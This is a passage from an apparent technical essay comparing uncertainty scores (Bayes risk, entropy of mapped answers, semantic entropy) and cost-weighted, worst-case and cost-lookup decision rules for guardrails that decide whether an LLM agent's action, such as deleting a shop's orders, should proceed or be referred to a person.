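This argument assumes one right outcome. For random outcomes, Tomov and colleagues have the model state probabilities in each response and compare those. The Bayes risk is then the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual responses. If an action fails one time in five and every response gives a 20 per cent chance of failure, the Bayes risk is zero. If two responses in ten give a 100 per cent chance of failure and the other eight give a zero per cent chance, it is 0.72 bits. The method separates known randomness from disagreement if the model can state the odds correctly.

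Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and compared several scores by their prediction rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much average quality improves when one discards the most uncertain answers first. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Across the four models, Bayes risk predicted quality best on four of the five structures. The table gives the range over the models, with the entropy of the answers after mapping in the middle column. That is the score closest to entropy over states or verdicts.

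| Structure | Bayes risk | Entropy of mapped answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label (trivia) | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Set of answers | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Graph of relations (summaries) | 0.49 to 0.68 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Embedding (translations) | 0.25 to 0.28 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.57 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.70 |

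The entropy of the mapped answers did about as well as Bayes risk only when the answer was a single label. A go or no-go verdict is also a single label, so these results give little reason to prefer Bayes risk for verdicts when both kinds of error are equally bad. They do support using it for predicted states, which are more like sets and graphs. Entropy probably failed on translations and summaries because nearly every sample differed from the others, so the score hardly varied.

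Part of the advantage comes from the grading, because the table measures quality with the same loss that defines the Bayes risk. When Tomov and colleagues graded the summaries by F1, another measure of overlap, a rival score beat Bayes risk for three of the four models. Bayes risk still came first for all four when they graded the summaries by whether the source text supported them. None of the experiments involved an agent's actions or penalized one kind of mistake many times more heavily than another.

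### When nobody knows the costs

Entropy over verdicts has the practical advantage of not requiring figures for how bad each error is. A shop's owner may know that the guardrail should block any loss of orders without knowing how many needless blocks one such loss is worth. To set such figures for an agent that also sends e-mails and makes payments, the designer would need a common scale for very different kinds of harm. An invented figure can lead to the wrong verdict. If losing the orders is actually as bad as 5 needless blocks instead of 50, the threshold rises from 2 to 17 per cent, and at p = 0.1 the guardrail should let the deletion run.

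Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, point out that choosing the option with the highest expected utility is optimal only for the utility the designer specified. In one test, language models wrote many reviews of a scientific paper, another model rated their usefulness for each possible score of the paper, and the system chose the review with the highest expected rating. The chosen reviews improved most in how actionable their advice was. Daheim and Gurevych suspect that the rating model gave this quality more weight because its instructions named it first.

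A defender of weighing costs can reply that the designer often needs only a rough comparison. If m of ten predictions call for a no-go, blocking is better whenever losing the orders is more than (10 − m)/m times as bad as a needless block. This threshold is 9 for one no-go and 4 for two. An owner who can't choose between a ratio of 50 and one of 200 may still be certain that it is above 9. The reversed ranking of p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 is similarly robust, since it holds for any ratio above 5.

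Using entropy doesn't avoid the judgment entirely, because someone has to set the threshold. A designer who accepts needless interruptions on 5 per cent of harmless actions has implicitly weighed those interruptions against the errors the threshold catches. But counting interruptions in a log is easier than estimating the cost of a lost order, and the designer can adjust the threshold as complaints or accidents come in.

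Another option is to choose the action with the best worst case, which requires knowing the losses but not exact probabilities. In the shop, the worst case is a loss of 50 for a go and 1 for a no-go, so this rule blocks every deletion that might still lose orders. Daheim and Gurevych tested such a rule on a mathematics tutoring system. From a set of teaching strategies built to include the right one 95 per cent of the time, the rule took the least favourable strategy for each reply and chose the reply that still scored best. The average quality score was 0.809, compared with 0.858 for ordinary sampling and 0.892 for expected utility. More than half of the sets included poor strategies, such as giving a generic answer, and the rule then chose replies that suited them. A guardrail that can seldom rule out disaster would similarly block so many actions that the agent becomes useless.

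A guardrail can also check whether it has the costs before using them. Yamin and colleagues trained one small model to recognise when a cost is missing and a second to make the decision when both costs are present. For five of the six models they tried, this pair was right in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, more than any single model they tested. The costs in these tests differed by a factor of 10 at most, much less than in the shop. A guardrail's first step could be an ordinary program that looks up the kind of action in a table of costs. If the table has no entry, the guardrail can count verdicts instead and call a person if at least one of ten is a no-go.
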